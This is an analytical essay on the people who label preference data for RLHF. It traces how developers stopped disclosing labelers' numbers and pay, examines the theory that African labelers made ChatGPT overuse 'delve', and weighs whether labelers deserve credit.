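Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI named labelers in its papers on summarization, WebGPT and InstructGPT. Developers have since trained on far more preference data but published far less about the people who produced it. By 2025, the documents they released with new models gave no headcounts, and some referred only to unnamed "vendors" or "platforms". There is good written evidence that trade secrecy and the mixing of human and model-generated data contributed to the drop in disclosure, but the evidence that confidentiality agreements did so is mostly indirect.

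### WebGPT's 56 contractors

For WebGPT, OpenAI's model for answering questions from web pages, Nakano and colleagues first hired ten freelancers through Upwork, who supplied about 25% of the data. They then used the vendor Surge AI to collect data faster, and 46 of its labelers supplied the rest.

To write a demonstration, a contractor answered a question using a browser with essentially the same information and actions as the model had. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about ten, so the 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons took roughly 5,100 hours. If the five contractors who supplied about half the data also worked half the hours, they averaged about 510 hours each, or almost 13 full-time weeks.

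A comparison could take ten minutes because, in the full procedure, contractors rated the trustworthiness of each source, marked how well the sources supported each claim, compared the answers on several criteria, and finally said which was more useful overall. For most of the project, the researchers required all these steps for a tenth of comparisons and only the final rating for the rest. They trained the reward model on the final rating alone, simplified to "better", "worse" or "equal", so "much better" counted the same as "better". They also tried training it on some of the other judgments, but its accuracy did not improve significantly.

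The acknowledgments name all ten Upwork contractors but only 25 of the 46 from Surge AI. Four of the 35 named contractors appear without a full surname: Kelli W., Brandon P., Brandy and Shannon. This suggests that contractors had some say in how they appeared, although Nakano and colleagues don't explain it. The 21 unnamed contractors may have preferred to stay anonymous, or OpenAI may not have known their names. The researchers also hired new contractors to compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers on Reddit, but don't report how many.

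The WebGPT paper is rated "named" on the four-level scale and links to the full instructions for both tasks. Nakano and colleagues report that most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree and that the researchers agreed with them 74% of the time. The paper is one of the fullest records of labeling, but it gives neither the hourly rate nor the contractors' countries.

### What developers published later

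In *Decoding Alignment*, the computer scientist Ilias Chalkidis examined documents for six families of models, the latest from August 2025. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, including how the developer hired and prepared labelers and how much preference data it collected, and graded the information from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published high-quality information, and only for early models. The table compares WebGPT with later models in Chalkidis's audit, which did not cover labelers' pay or names.

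| Model | Preference data | Labelers |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | About 21,500 comparisons | 56 people from Upwork and Surge AI |
| GPT-4 (2023) | "Additional" comparisons, no total | Nothing beyond what OpenAI had published on InstructGPT |
| Llama 2 (2023) | About 1.4 million comparisons | Screening tests, but no headcount or demographics |
| Gemini 1 (2023) | No total | Diversity considered for "certain" projects, no headcount |
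| Llama 3 (2024) | No total | Nothing on hiring |
| Claude 3 and 4 (2024 and 2025) | No total | Hired through several unnamed platforms |
| Llama 4 (2025) | No total | Unnamed vendors |
| GPT-5 (2025) | No total | Nothing |

Alibaba's documents for its Qwen models likewise mention people who rank answers but give no information about hiring. The Qwen 2.5 documents do list the qualities that labelers were to look for.

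Llama 2 is the most informative of the later cases. Meta tested candidates on grammar, reading comprehension, writing and sensitive topics, although these tests may have applied only to people who wrote demonstrations. Labelers who made comparisons wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and marked how much better the chosen one was. Unlike OpenAI with WebGPT, Meta used the strength of the preference in training, by adding a margin *m* to the usual loss:

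$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

The margin is larger when the labeler expresses a stronger preference. If the chosen reply's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the loss is about 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the two rewards further apart. Meta's reward model therefore learned more from each judgment than WebGPT's did, even though Meta published less about the labelers.

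The growth in labeling does not explain why Meta gave no headcount. At two minutes each, roughly the pace of OpenAI's summarization labelers, 1.4 million comparisons would take about 47,000 hours. That is a year's work for 23 people, or three months' work for about 90. The real team may have been several times larger, but a list of its names would still have fitted on a page or two, and a headcount would have taken only a single number.

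Chalkidis accepts that trade secrecy may have contributed to the decline but gives more weight to three other explanations: developers now write mostly about reasoning and other new capabilities, they may have nothing new to report about how they collect human feedback, and they rely more on AI feedback. The second could explain why developers describe their methods more briefly, but not why they leave out the number of labelers, because a developer that collects new comparisons for a new model has a new workforce to report.

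Chalkidis also calls the silence "labor obfuscation", meaning that it hides how much the models depend on human work, and cites press reports about outsourcing. But two of the reporters cited, Perrigo and Rowe, wrote about safety tagging at Sama, so their reports are weak evidence about who made the comparisons for GPT-4 or Llama 3.

Even this audit, which is sympathetic to labelers, credits customers with some of their work. Customers wrote about 41,000 of the prompts OpenAI used to collect preference data, but OpenAI's labelers ranked the answers. Chalkidis writes that the customers supplied the preference data on those prompts, and wonders how they could have done the task without instructions. This reading credits the labelers with only the other 10,000 or so prompts, a fifth of the work they did.

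### How labelers drop out of the record

Subcontracting is the most obvious reason labelers go unnamed. Anthropic says in its document for Claude 3 that data work platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". A developer with this arrangement may never learn who the workers are or what they earn, though it could still ask. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's labelers partly through Scale AI and still named nearly the whole team. For WebGPT, it named every Upwork freelancer but only about half of the people from Surge AI, which fits the idea that a vendor makes names harder to collect.

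Vendors' own publicity is not a reliable guide to who labeled the data for a model. Lambert reports that some data companies have listed customers they never worked with, then said they didn't know how it had happened.

According to Lambert, vendors' default contract terms often forbid buyers to openly release what they make from the data. This is direct evidence that contracts limit what developers can publish, but it concerns datasets and other products, not labelers' names or wages. Separately, workers' confidentiality agreements, which the Data Labelers Association opposes, and project code names like those on Remotasks make it hard for labelers to speak publicly about their work. It is only an inference that these practices led developers to leave labelers out of their own documents.

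Labelers also become harder to trace when developers combine data from several sources. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on its own comparisons and on public collections, including Anthropic's conversations and the data from OpenAI's summarization and WebGPT projects. Some of the people thanked in OpenAI's acknowledgments therefore probably helped train a competitor's model without working for Meta or any of its vendors. Meta also used data from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where unpaid users vote on answers, so even a complete list of the people it hired would have left out many whose judgments went into Llama 2.

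More recently, developers have mixed human judgments with model-generated data. For GPT-4, OpenAI generated comparisons meant to reduce false statements and added them to the reward model's training data. Meta later reported that models generated most of Llama 3's training data. People still contributed, sometimes by editing the better of two replies, which produced a ranking with the edited version first, the original second and the rejected reply third. For Llama 4, Meta wrote only that it combined vendors' human-made data with synthetic data, and gave no separate totals.

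For the most recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, Chalkidis could not tell how the developers used human-collected data in training, or whether they used it at all. This makes it harder to fault them for omitting labelers, because a developer that had replaced nearly all its human comparisons with AI feedback would have few labelers to report. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since large developers still pay vendors such as Mercor, though not all of that money is for training data.

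### Labor in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The 2023 and 2024 editions included a group of indicators on labor. One was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labor (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*).

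All ten companies in the first edition were opaque about labor. In 2024 the average total score rose from 37 to 58, and labor was one of the three areas in which companies disclosed the most new information. But much of the new information on labor was statements that companies did not use human labor to create training data, which gives readers no information about the labelers at companies that did.

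Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, moved labor into a group of 12 indicators on how companies acquire data. Three of the 12 concern human-made data:

- the five largest sources of new human-made data
- the instructions the developer gives for producing it
- how the workers are paid, where they are, and what protections they have

Wan and colleagues give each company's score for the whole group of indicators but not for these three, though the group score limits what a company can have disclosed about labor. The other nine indicators have nothing to do with labor, so a company with *k* points must have earned at least *k* − 9 of them for labor. IBM, with 12 points, must have earned all three labor points, and OpenAI, with one point, can have earned at most one.

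| Company | Points out of 12 | Possible points for labor |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 each | 0 |

Meta's maximum is two because, according to Wan and colleagues, it stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data. The 2024 index scored Meta on Llama 2, and the 2025 index on Llama 4. The reduced disclosure agrees with Chalkidis's finding that Meta published much less about its labelers for Llama 4.

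Meta's case is better evidence of decline than the fall in the average total score from 58 to about 41, because Wan and colleagues replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The researchers used public documents to compile reports for six companies that did not agree, including Anthropic, while companies that wrote their own reports could earn points by disclosing new information.

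Wan and colleagues also awarded the point if a company said it lacked some information and named the party that had it. They generally did the same if the company explained clearly that a contract prohibited disclosure. A point for labor practices therefore doesn't guarantee that readers can learn what anyone was paid. OpenAI, for example, could in principle have earned the point by naming its vendors and explaining what it did not know. Its score is consistent with at most one such disclosure, so vendors' control of the information is not enough to explain its silence.

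### Companies' reasons and the case for anonymity

For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it withheld information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of its training data and how it acquired the data could help someone poison it (deliberately corrupt it to change the model's behavior), and that details of its computing and model design could reveal trade secrets.

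These reasons apply to some facts about labelers better than to others. A competitor could copy labeling instructions, which can record thousands of decisions about how a model should behave. A company might also reasonably worry that outsiders who knew where it recruited could apply for the job and submit harmful labels. But a competitor would learn much less about how to train a model from labelers' average wage, the countries where they live or the protections they receive. Companies may have other reasons to withhold these facts, such as avoiding criticism of low pay or keeping their budgets private.

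Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data. That helps explain secrecy about books and websites, but hardly explains secrecy about pay. They also argue that the wide range of scores shows how much disclosure depends on each company's choice. IBM earned every point for how it built its model, so full disclosure on these indicators is possible. But IBM may have had more to gain from disclosure than OpenAI, because it sells to businesses that want to know where a model's data came from. Many of OpenAI's customers are individuals, who are less likely to choose a chatbot on that basis.

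The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to improve future scores. The effect on disclosure about labor is less certain, since a summary could leave out who made the data and under what conditions.

Privacy is a better reason for leaving out names than any that companies gave the index. A labeler who judges answers about religion, elections or sexual abuse could face harassment from people who dislike the resulting model. Someone who wanted to corrupt the training data could also offer a named labeler a bribe. Labelers may fear for their jobs, as TIME's sources at Sama did. One practical answer, suggested by the partial names in the WebGPT paper, is to ask each labeler whether to print a full name, part of one or none.

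The privacy argument is much weaker for headcounts, pay and instructions, which developers can publish without identifying anyone. Statistics about small teams need some care. The InstructGPT paper names its team and reports nationalities, some with a single respondent, so a reader might match some names to countries. Reporting regions instead of countries would reduce that risk and still show where the work took place.

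## The word "delve" and the search for labelers' traces

Developers publish so little about their labelers that some people have looked for clues in how chatbots write. The best-known clue is the word "delve". According to a popular theory, ChatGPT overuses it because Africans who write a formal variety of English trained the model. There is fairly good evidence that post-training makes models favor certain words. But nobody has shown that African labelers caused ChatGPT to overuse "delve", and no public record shows how many Africans wrote or compared answers for it.

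### How the theory began

The word did become much more common after ChatGPT's release. The share of entries in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that contained a form of "delve" rose almost 17-fold between 2022 and the first part of 2024, but only to about 0.6%, according to figures in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*

In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that an email proposing a project to him had used the word "delve", which he took as a sign of ChatGPT. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that many Nigerians objected. One reply it collected said Nigerians had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots. The Nigerian novelist Michael Chiedoziem Chukwudera, in *Artificial Intelligence, Neocolonialism, and the Politics of the English Language*, defended people's right to use English in their own way, whatever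 native speakers expect. He did not suggest that labelers had passed the word on to ChatGPT.

Alex Hern made that connection in the Guardian nine days after Graham's post. In a passage quoted in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026), Hern wrote that Nigerians use "delve" much more in business English than people in England or the US do. He argued that workers had supplied examples in that style, producing a system that "writes slightly like an African". Two days later, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory". The blog post *The Word 'Delve'* (2025) presented a Kenyan version as fact, saying that OpenAI needed thousands of workers to help align ChatGPT and turned to Kenya. About three dozen Kenyans are known to have worked for OpenAI, and they tagged harmful text.

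Some explanations of the resemblance hold that the model learned the style from its training text, before any labeler saw its answers. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang describes being asked to redo a proposal with "a more human touch". He traces his style to Kenya's primary school exams, for which pupils memorized lists of "wow words", and ChatGPT's to the formal books and documents it was trained on. An essay quoted in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) attributes the resemblance to Nigerian usage that models picked up from the internet.

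Hern's theory needs four things to be true:

1. "Delve" is more common in the labelers' English than in British or American English.
2. Those labelers worked on the model in question.
3. They used the word in demonstrations, or preferred answers that contained it.
4. Training turned their habit or preference into overuse.

### Is "delve" especially African?

Ugwuanyi searched a large collection of online news from 2010 onward and found "delve into" most often in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries. This is good evidence against treating "delve" as distinctively African, but it doesn't settle Hern's narrower claim, which compared Nigeria with England and the US and was about business English, not news. Some of the articles in the collection date from after 2022, when the phrase's frequency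 nearly tripled, possibly because journalists were using chatbots.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries. They found no sign that the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common in any one variety of English. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, and "delve" appears about once or twice per million words in ordinary text, so one extra article could double a country's count.

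The evidence supporting Hern is just as weak. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in a Nigerian collection as in an American one. The Nigerian figure is based on only five pairs of adjacent words containing "delve". Each use of a word normally appears in two pairs, so there may have been only three uses.

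### Did African labelers work on ChatGPT?

OpenAI reported, however, that the labelers for InstructGPT, one of the models closest to the original ChatGPT, lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI may have used other people for ChatGPT itself or for later versions, but it hasn't published who they were.

Some Africans, including Kenyans on Scale AI's Remotasks platform, certainly rated chatbot answers. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, by Stephanie Wangari and Gayathri Vaidyanathan, reports on a map of outsourcing firms' workers in 39 African countries. It also reports that contracts often limit what these firms can disclose, and that some firms did not fully answer legal requests for workers' data. Knowing that a firm employs people in Lagos doesn't reveal which model they worked on, or whether they ranked chatbot answers or drew boxes around cars in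 images.

### Do labelers prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward began by identifying 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than people did. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 0.3 times in PubMed abstracts.

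They then recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts of the same paper, one with some of these words and one without. After they excluded careless participants, the remaining 607 ratings showed no significant preference either way. When the first sentence of an abstract contained "delve", participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. They may already have associated the word with ChatGPT, which labelers in 2022 would have had no reason to do. The test was also flawed because ChatGPT had to work the words into abstracts where they did not always fit.

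Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the design. They had a Llama model write hundreds of versions of each abstract, then paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words that post-training seemed to have promoted and one with few. Because labelers often come from poorer countries, the researchers recruited 400 people from such countries, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. Participants chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions.

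The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts. It gives the same average, with a *z* value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 33.2, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. But this *z* value measures the distance from zero, and a preference has to be measured from 50%. The average is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

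Even a firm result would not have confirmed Hern's theory. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing "delve" or another of the best-known AI words, to avoid the problem they had had in India. They also had no comparison group from Britain or the US, so they could not have told whether a preference had anything to do with African English.

Later authors have sometimes overlooked these limits. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says Juzek and Ward concluded that preference training is the most likely origin of "delve". But their 2024 evidence was mixed, and their 2025 experiment did not include the word.

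### From a slight preference to a habit

A preference of 52.4% sounds too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a reward gap of

$$\Delta r = \ln \frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

A model that fully maximizes OpenAI's 2019 objective, with a drift penalty of strength β, multiplies the odds of writing the preferred version instead of the other by

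$$e^{\Delta r / \beta}$$

If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 2.6, and if β is 0.05, by almost seven. Real training doesn't reach this maximum exactly, but the calculation supports Juzek and Ward's suggestion that preferences too slight for anyone to notice can become obvious habits. By the same reasoning, a difference between Nigerian and American labelers could be too small to show up in a study of 400 people yet still affect a model.

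Comparisons of models before and after post-training provide the best evidence for the fourth link. In 2025, Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, and had each version write the rest. Only the Instruct version had gone through post-training, which included training on preferences.

| Word | Base version, uses per million words | Instruct version, uses per million words |
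|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |

Of 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common in the Instruct version. Both versions had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same general text, so post-training must account for most of the change.

The cause need not be labelers' preferences. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers, and Meta says models generated most of the examples used for Llama 3. A model can therefore pick up a word from another model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the example answers for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*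 (2026) reports that OLMo 3's developers built 125,000 preference pairs with a fixed rule and had GPT-4.1 judge another 125,000. If OLMo 3 overuses a word, it may reflect the taste of people who labeled for another company years earlier, or it may not reflect any labeler's taste.

### A test of Nigerian influence

Chooi's 2026 study is the most direct attempt to connect a model's style to labelers' nationality. Scale AI closed Remotasks to workers in Nigeria in March 2024, between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Nigerians had helped train only Llama 2, its post-training should have moved it closer to Nigerian English.

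Chooi had the models answer standard test prompts and compared how often each two-word sequence appeared in their answers with how often it appeared in collections of Nigerian and American writing. Chooi measured the difference using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | Difference |
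|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 after post-training | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 after post-training | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Post-training moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both Nigerian and American English. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it, but this is true only relative to American English, because Llama 2 moved less far from Nigerian English than from American English.

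A bigger problem for the theory is that both base models were closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one before any labeler could have influenced them. The most likely reason is that the two collections contain different kinds of writing, and Chooi accepts that this could also explain the main result. Llama 2's answers did favor "it is" over "it's", which fits the formal style that Nigerian schools teach. But a change in Meta's instructions or example answers between the two models could also explain this preference.

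The counts for "delve" are too small to be conclusive, but they give Hern little support. After post-training, Llama 2 produced seven word pairs containing "delve", while Llama 3.1, which Nigerians supposedly did not train, produced 12 in a similar amount of text.

The study also has to assume the second link. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, partly because Meta later bought 49% of the company. Even if Meta did, nothing published shows that Scale AI, which had workers in many countries, assigned Llama 2 work to Nigerians. The March closure also doesn't rule out Nigerian influence on Llama 3.1, since Meta could have kept using comparisons collected earlier.

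### What a model's style can reveal

When a developer releases a model both before and after post-training, outsiders can tell roughly when a habit appeared. They can't do this for ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not released the versions they would need. Knowing when a habit appeared also doesn't show who caused it, because different causes can produce the same habit. Juzek and Ward point out that almost all of their 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Labelers tend to be young, so they may have favored the vocabulary of their generation rather than their country. Hurried labelers of any nationality might also take an impressive word as a sign of a good answer. Or labelers may have been following instructions, as they probably were when they rewarded InstructGPT's hedging.

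Models' favorite words also vary in ways that labelers' nationality does not obviously explain. In Juzek and Ward's 2024 tests, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words in ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 in GPT-4o-mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Some favorites are ordinary words in every variety of English. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), one of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models used "world" in as many as 63%.

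The pattern also appears in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), a Korean study, compared model-written continuations of text with human ones and reports that a verb meaning something like "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Models may tend to overuse such verbs in any language, or they may carry a habit learned from English-speaking labelers into other languages.

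OpenAI's investigation of a different word shows how much easier it is to trace a model's word choices with internal records. Its models had begun mentioning goblins unusually often, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. An outsider who saw only the models' output might have attributed the habit to the labelers' tastes. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the reward and filtered its training data.

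Comparable records for "delve" would include labelers' countries, the dates they worked, and whether they wrote answers or ranked them. OpenAI could use them to check whether the word was more common in the answers Nigerian labelers wrote or preferred than in other labelers' work. Researchers without the records could train one copy of a model on Nigerian labelers' preferences and another on American labelers' preferences, keeping everything else the same, as Chooi proposes. If only the copy trained on Nigerian preferences began to use "delve", that would show that Nigerian labelers could have caused ChatGPT to use the word, but not that any of them had worked on ChatGPT.

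## Should labelers be credited as makers of RLHF?

Labelers helped make the models trained with RLHF, but researchers devised the method. Labelers therefore have a good claim to a place in the history and to an acknowledgment, but usually not to authorship. Pay is a separate matter, because labeling takes the same time whether or not the labeler is credited.

Arguments about credit often fail to distinguish authorship, acknowledgment, pay and inclusion in the historical record. Authors take responsibility for a work as well as praise for it. An acknowledgment records that someone helped. Pay compensates people for their time, skill and risk. A history explains how something came about, and it can include people's contributions without naming them.

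### Projects that chose differently

OpenAssistant recruited volunteers to build an open alternative to the private data behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. They wrote prompts and answers, rated them, and ranked the answers, so they produced both demonstrations and comparisons. If a task took three minutes on average, they worked about 31,000 hours, or more than 15 years of full-time work for one person.

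The paper has fewer than 20 authors. A note on its first page links to a list of volunteers who chose to be named. Volunteers also earned points and places on public leaderboards. They gained points when others ranked their answers highly and lost points when others marked their answers as spam. Of 270 people who answered a survey, over 95% were glad to have contributed, although about 41% found the tasks repetitive. Active volunteers were the most likely to reply.

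Aya, a project led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, collected prompts and answers in 65 languages for training models by imitation. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) has 33 authors and reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. Volunteers who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions earned certificates and clothing, and the dataset's documentation names the most active.

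To discourage people from chasing quantity alone, Aya ranked volunteers by a score that depended on other volunteers' opinions:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\, Q - 3) \times E + \frac{T_+}{T} \times C$$

*E* is the number of existing examples a volunteer edited, and *Q* is the average rating of those edits from 1 to 5, where 3 means no noticeable improvement. *C* is the number of new examples the volunteer wrote, and *T*₊/*T* is the share of the reviewed ones that got positive feedback. Someone who made 200 edits with an average rating of 4.5 and wrote 100 examples, with 80% positive feedback, would score 380. Someone who wrote the same examples but made 400 edits with an average rating of 3.2 would score 160.

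Even small rewards were hard to distribute fairly. Aya's organizers could not send gifts to volunteers in Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Shipping a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294. The volunteers worked for recognition, while a separate group on the same project earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour for correcting machine-translated test prompts.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very difficult questions for testing AI models, went furthest in crediting contributors. It offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question, and nearly 1,000 people contributed questions. The paper orders the question writers by how many of their questions were in the exam, and many eligible people chose to remain anonymous. It also names the project's auditors.

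Writers competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions therefore won no money. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question the models couldn't answer, so the prize pool was about $7 per attempt. Unlike OpenAI's summarization labelers, who earned an hourly wage, a writer whose questions all failed the exam's checks got neither money nor co-authorship.

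| Project | Contributors' work | Public credit | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations and rankings | Names in the acknowledgments | Paid, at an unpublished rate |
| OpenAssistant | Prompts, answers, ratings and rankings | Names on a website, for those who wanted it | None |
| Aya | Writing and editing prompts and answers | Most active volunteers named in the documentation | None for volunteers |
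| Humanity's Last Exam | Exam questions with solutions | Optional co-authorship for any accepted question | Prizes for up to 550 questions |

Scale AI organized the exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Scale had also supplied the labelers for OpenAI's 2019 language experiments, whose paper identified none of them. The exam shows that organizers can credit hundreds of contributors on a paper when they want to.

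Its rule is harder to apply to comparisons than to exam questions, which stand alone and have identifiable writers. OpenAssistant's settings called for three volunteers to rank the same answers, and its software then combined their rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs, so no volunteer can claim the combined ranking as their own.

The exam is also used to test models, not to train them with RLHF. Its question writers most resemble Anthropic's red-teamers, who devised their own attacks. Under the exam's rule, each of the 324 red-teamers with a usable attack could have become a co-author.

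### Precedents for including labelers

The best-known study of uncredited workers in science is Shapin's *The Invisible Technician* (1989), which examines the people who worked in the laboratory of Robert Boyle, a 17th-century natural philosopher known for his experiments on air. *The invisible drones*, a 1990 Science Musings column about Shapin's article, reports that Boyle directed and dictated while assistants built apparatus, prepared chemicals and performed experiments. It explains that scientists justified sole authorship by separating knowledge from skill and thought from labor. Shapin traced this separation to social class.

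*modest witnesses* quotes Shapin's statement that technicians "made machines work, but they could not make knowledge". Boyle mentioned technicians mostly as sources of trouble, such as when a pump exploded or a material turned out to be impure.

Writers on RLHF often credit good results to "human feedback" and blame bad ones on labelers. Casper and colleagues discuss labelers mainly to explain what can go wrong, and OpenAI attributed the copied summaries of 2019 to labelers' haste.

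But labelers and technicians were left out of the record in different ways. According to *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016), conventional histories of science never included technicians in the first place. Several early RLHF papers named labelers, but later historians of the technique left them out. Their contributions also differed, because Boyle's pump should have given the same result whoever operated it, whereas a labeler's choice is itself the measurement. Labelers are therefore more essential to the result than many technicians, but they also resemble survey respondents, whom researchers rarely name.

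In a broadcast about Boyle's assistant Denis Papin, Lienhard argues that leaving assistants out of the history of science harms science. He says that scientists become confused about their own past, and that a system of servants can handle routine work but fails when new ideas are needed. Papin had ideas of his own and went on to do early work on the steam engine. Anthropic's red-teaming project gives this argument some support. Some workers who could choose their own topics found attacks that reviewers struggled to classify, although others reused a template to save time.

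The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argued in their 1999 article *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People may see the result and ignore the worker, as employers often do with domestic servants, or see the worker and overlook much of the work, as happens with nurses. RLHF has examples of both. Readers can see what Anthropic's red-teamers wrote but not their names, and they can see the names of InstructGPT's labelers but not what each of them did.

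Star and Strauss also warned that visibility can hurt workers, since managers can monitor and ration a task once someone has recorded it. Labelers already face plenty of monitoring. Sama's workers had quotas, and OpenAI's researchers measured how often each summarization labeler agreed with them. Williams and Miceli cite the scholar Noopur Raval, who asks how, and for whom, such work is invisible. Readers of RLHF papers know little about the labelers' work, even though managers often know a great deal about it.

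Williams and Miceli argue that visibility is not enough. They also call for wages that reflect the nature and value of the work, enforceable labor standards, and a say for workers in decisions that affect them, none of which a name in a paper's acknowledgments provides.

Credit for routine work can depend heavily on making a discovery, as the history of "computers", people who did calculations by hand, shows. Henrietta Swan Leavitt measured stars on photographic plates for Harvard's observatory and noticed that among certain stars of varying brightness, the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. Astronomers used this relation to measure distances. The observatory's director, Edward Pickering, published the 1912 announcement under his own name, though he stated in its opening sentence that Leavitt had prepared it.

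Leavitt's case supports crediting a labeler who notices something new. It gives weaker support for crediting labelers in general, because historians remember Leavitt for a discovery and have forgotten most of the people who made similar measurements. RLHF also gives labelers few chances to make such a discovery, because a labeler normally sees one prompt at a time, while the reward model learns the patterns across thousands of them.

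ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that transformed computer vision, is closer to RLHF in time and method. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, said in a 2015 talk that almost 50,000 workers in 167 countries had helped clean, sort and label its images. As with RLHF, researchers hired people online and became known for what they built from the results. But ImageNet's workers mostly checked whether a photograph showed a particular thing, such as a breed of dog. That question usually has a correct answer, so several workers' votes could settle it. Labelers who compare two pieces of advice may disagree without anyone being wrong, and their disagreement can change how the model behaves.

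### Reasons for withholding credit

Labelers did not invent RLHF, just as survey respondents did not invent polling. Other people proposed learning from comparisons, designed the reward model and chose the training algorithm. Many people think credit should go to whoever had the idea, and on this view labelers are not makers of RLHF.

However, histories of RLHF credit people for making the method work as well as for the ideas behind it. Christiano and colleagues presented scale as their main contribution in 2017, and later milestones such as InstructGPT matter largely because the method worked well on a new kind of task. If making the method work is worth recording, so is the labeling that helped. The researchers still deserve authorship, but a history of RLHF's development should explain what labelers did.

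Labelers may also be interchangeable. People who had not helped train InstructGPT preferred its answers about as often as the labelers who had, and in 2017 experiments with video games, a program that used the game's score usually matched or beat human labelers. If OpenAI could have replaced any one of its labelers without much effect, it may seem odd to call that person a maker of the model.

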